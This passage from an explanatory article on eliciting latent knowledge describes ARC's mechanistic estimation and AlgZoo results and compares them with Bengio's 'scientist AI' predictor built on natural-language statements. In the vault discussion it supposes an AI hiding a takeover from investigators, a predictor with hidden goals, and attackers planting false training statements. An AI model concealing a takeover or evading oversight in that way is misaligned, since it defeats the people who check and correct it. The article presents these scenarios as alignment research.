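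For a network with *n* values in each layer and a small enough target error ε, ARC's best method takes time proportional to *n*/ε², compared with *n*²/ε² for running examples. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 values, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that running examples did. Its advantage is even greater for rare events. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, with about as much computation as running *N* examples, the method can sometimes estimate a probability 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%. ARC has launched a contest to improve on these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

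Training makes the problem much harder because it creates structure that the method doesn't track. ARC compares the result for random networks to the first step of a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how much more difficult. It is a collection of tiny trained networks, including some that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts a network as explained if it can estimate the network's accuracy from the weights well enough:

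| Adjustable values | Length of list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

The smallest network compares two numbers, x₀ and x₁, by computing a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the network always gives the right answer. In the other two regions, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so the network is wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

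The 432-value network has far too many regions to check one by one. ARC worked out what several of its neurons do, including one that tracks the largest number so far, and used the idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But ARC couldn't turn this partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. A commenter on *returning to arc* reported calculating the accuracy from the weights, but kept the code private.

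In that announcement of his return, Christiano describes ARC's work as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

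Success wouldn't automatically solve the vault problem. Christiano writes in the comments that people could ask for the probability that something would look terribly wrong if they investigated, which should jump when a model starts trying to take over. But if the AI could hide the takeover from investigators, the answer would be falsely reassuring. ARC would then have to return to the causes of what people observe, as in the two-sensor method.

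### Hidden variables written as sentences

Bengio designs the predictor so that people can question it directly. He calls it a *scientist AI*, and founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to build it. Each of its variables is a statement in ordinary language, such as "the diamond is in the vault". Training aims to make its answers match

P(Y | X, D)

which is the probability of a statement Y given some context X and all the training data D. People don't need labels for every statement, because Bengio expects the predictor to understand new sentences from its experience with others, as language models do.

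The training data distinguishes what is true from what people say. A proven theorem can appear as a fact, but a social media post, or even a claim in a scientific paper, appears only as "someone wrote X". The predictor then has to explain why someone wrote X. It may be true, or the writer may have been mistaken or had a reason to lie.

This addresses the human simulator quite directly. ARC's reporter learns from labels as though they were correct. Bengio's predictor would learn only that a labeller *wrote* that the diamond was in the vault, so you can ask it where the diamond is separately from what a person would say. Suppose the labeller in the small vault writes that the diamond is there after every clean video. On a plain plan, the statement should raise the probability that the diamond is there from 50% to 99.0%. On the exotic plan, the probability should rise only from 5.0% to 5.2%,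 because the labeller would probably have written the same thing after a theft.

Bengio doesn't claim that this fully solves ELK. His predictor can answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and it might return "unknown" for something it could have worked out. But he argues that with enough data and computation, its confident answers will be trustworthy. For uncertain events, people can ask whether the probability of harm lies in a certain range, a question with a true-or-false answer. Rejecting every plan that the predictor can't confidently classify as safe would then protect the owner.

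The weak point is that the sentences might change meaning. Bengio says he can't completely rule this out, and suggests testing whether the predictor uses words as an ordinary language model does. If all the statements that people know to be true about the vault concern plain plans, the predictor could learn to treat "the diamond is in the vault" as meaning "a viewer would conclude that the diamond is in the vault". It would then confidently answer "true" for the exotic plan instead of "unknown". This would recreate the human simulator problem, and comparing the predictor with an ordinary language model might not reveal the mistake.

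Bengio's other main claim is that the predictor will have no goals of its own. He measures agency by how unlikely a random policy would be to succeed. If one move in 100 is good in Go, and a win takes 100 good moves, a random policy wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. He argues that predictors with hidden goals are similarly rare, so training is very unlikely to find one by accident, provided that it never rewards a predictor for influencing the world. Rarity alone seems a weak argument, since accurate predictors are also extremely rare and training finds them. Even if the predictor has no goals and its forecasts are honest, a search through those forecasts can still select tampering.

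One audience member asked whether attackers could plant false statements in the data. Bengio answered that only statements from carefully chosen sources would count as fact. Another pointed out that a system able to predict agents could itself act as one. Bengio agreed that people could use it that way, but said they could avoid this by asking only what is true and not what an agent would do.

### What each proposal assumes about the predictor

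| | Where the facts about the vault are | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-net picture | In hidden nodes that determine the human's nodes | Labels, and a way to favour the direct translator |
| ARC's explanations | Anywhere in the computation | Sensors, and ordinary cases with almost no tampering |
| Bengio's predictor | In statements written in ordinary language | Statements known to be true, with everything else marked as what someone said |

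ARC's proposal assumes the least about the predictor's internals. The predictor could be a tangle of rules with no node for the diamond, as long as an algorithm can distinguish the way a real diamond leads to a clean video from the way a forged one does. The example of the Carmichael numbers suggested that even this may not always be possible.

Bengio avoids the translation by choosing the variables, which are sentences, in advance. This helps only if the predictor uses those sentences to compute its predictions. If it computed mostly with other internal values and produced the sentences at the end, people would again need to know how those values related to the sentences.

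Neither approach would be easy to apply to a finished network that someone else has trained. Bengio's requires preparing the data and training the model in a new way. The Alignment Research Center overview says that ARC expects to have to watch a network while it trains, because a finished network's workings could be too scrambled for anyone to recover from the weights.
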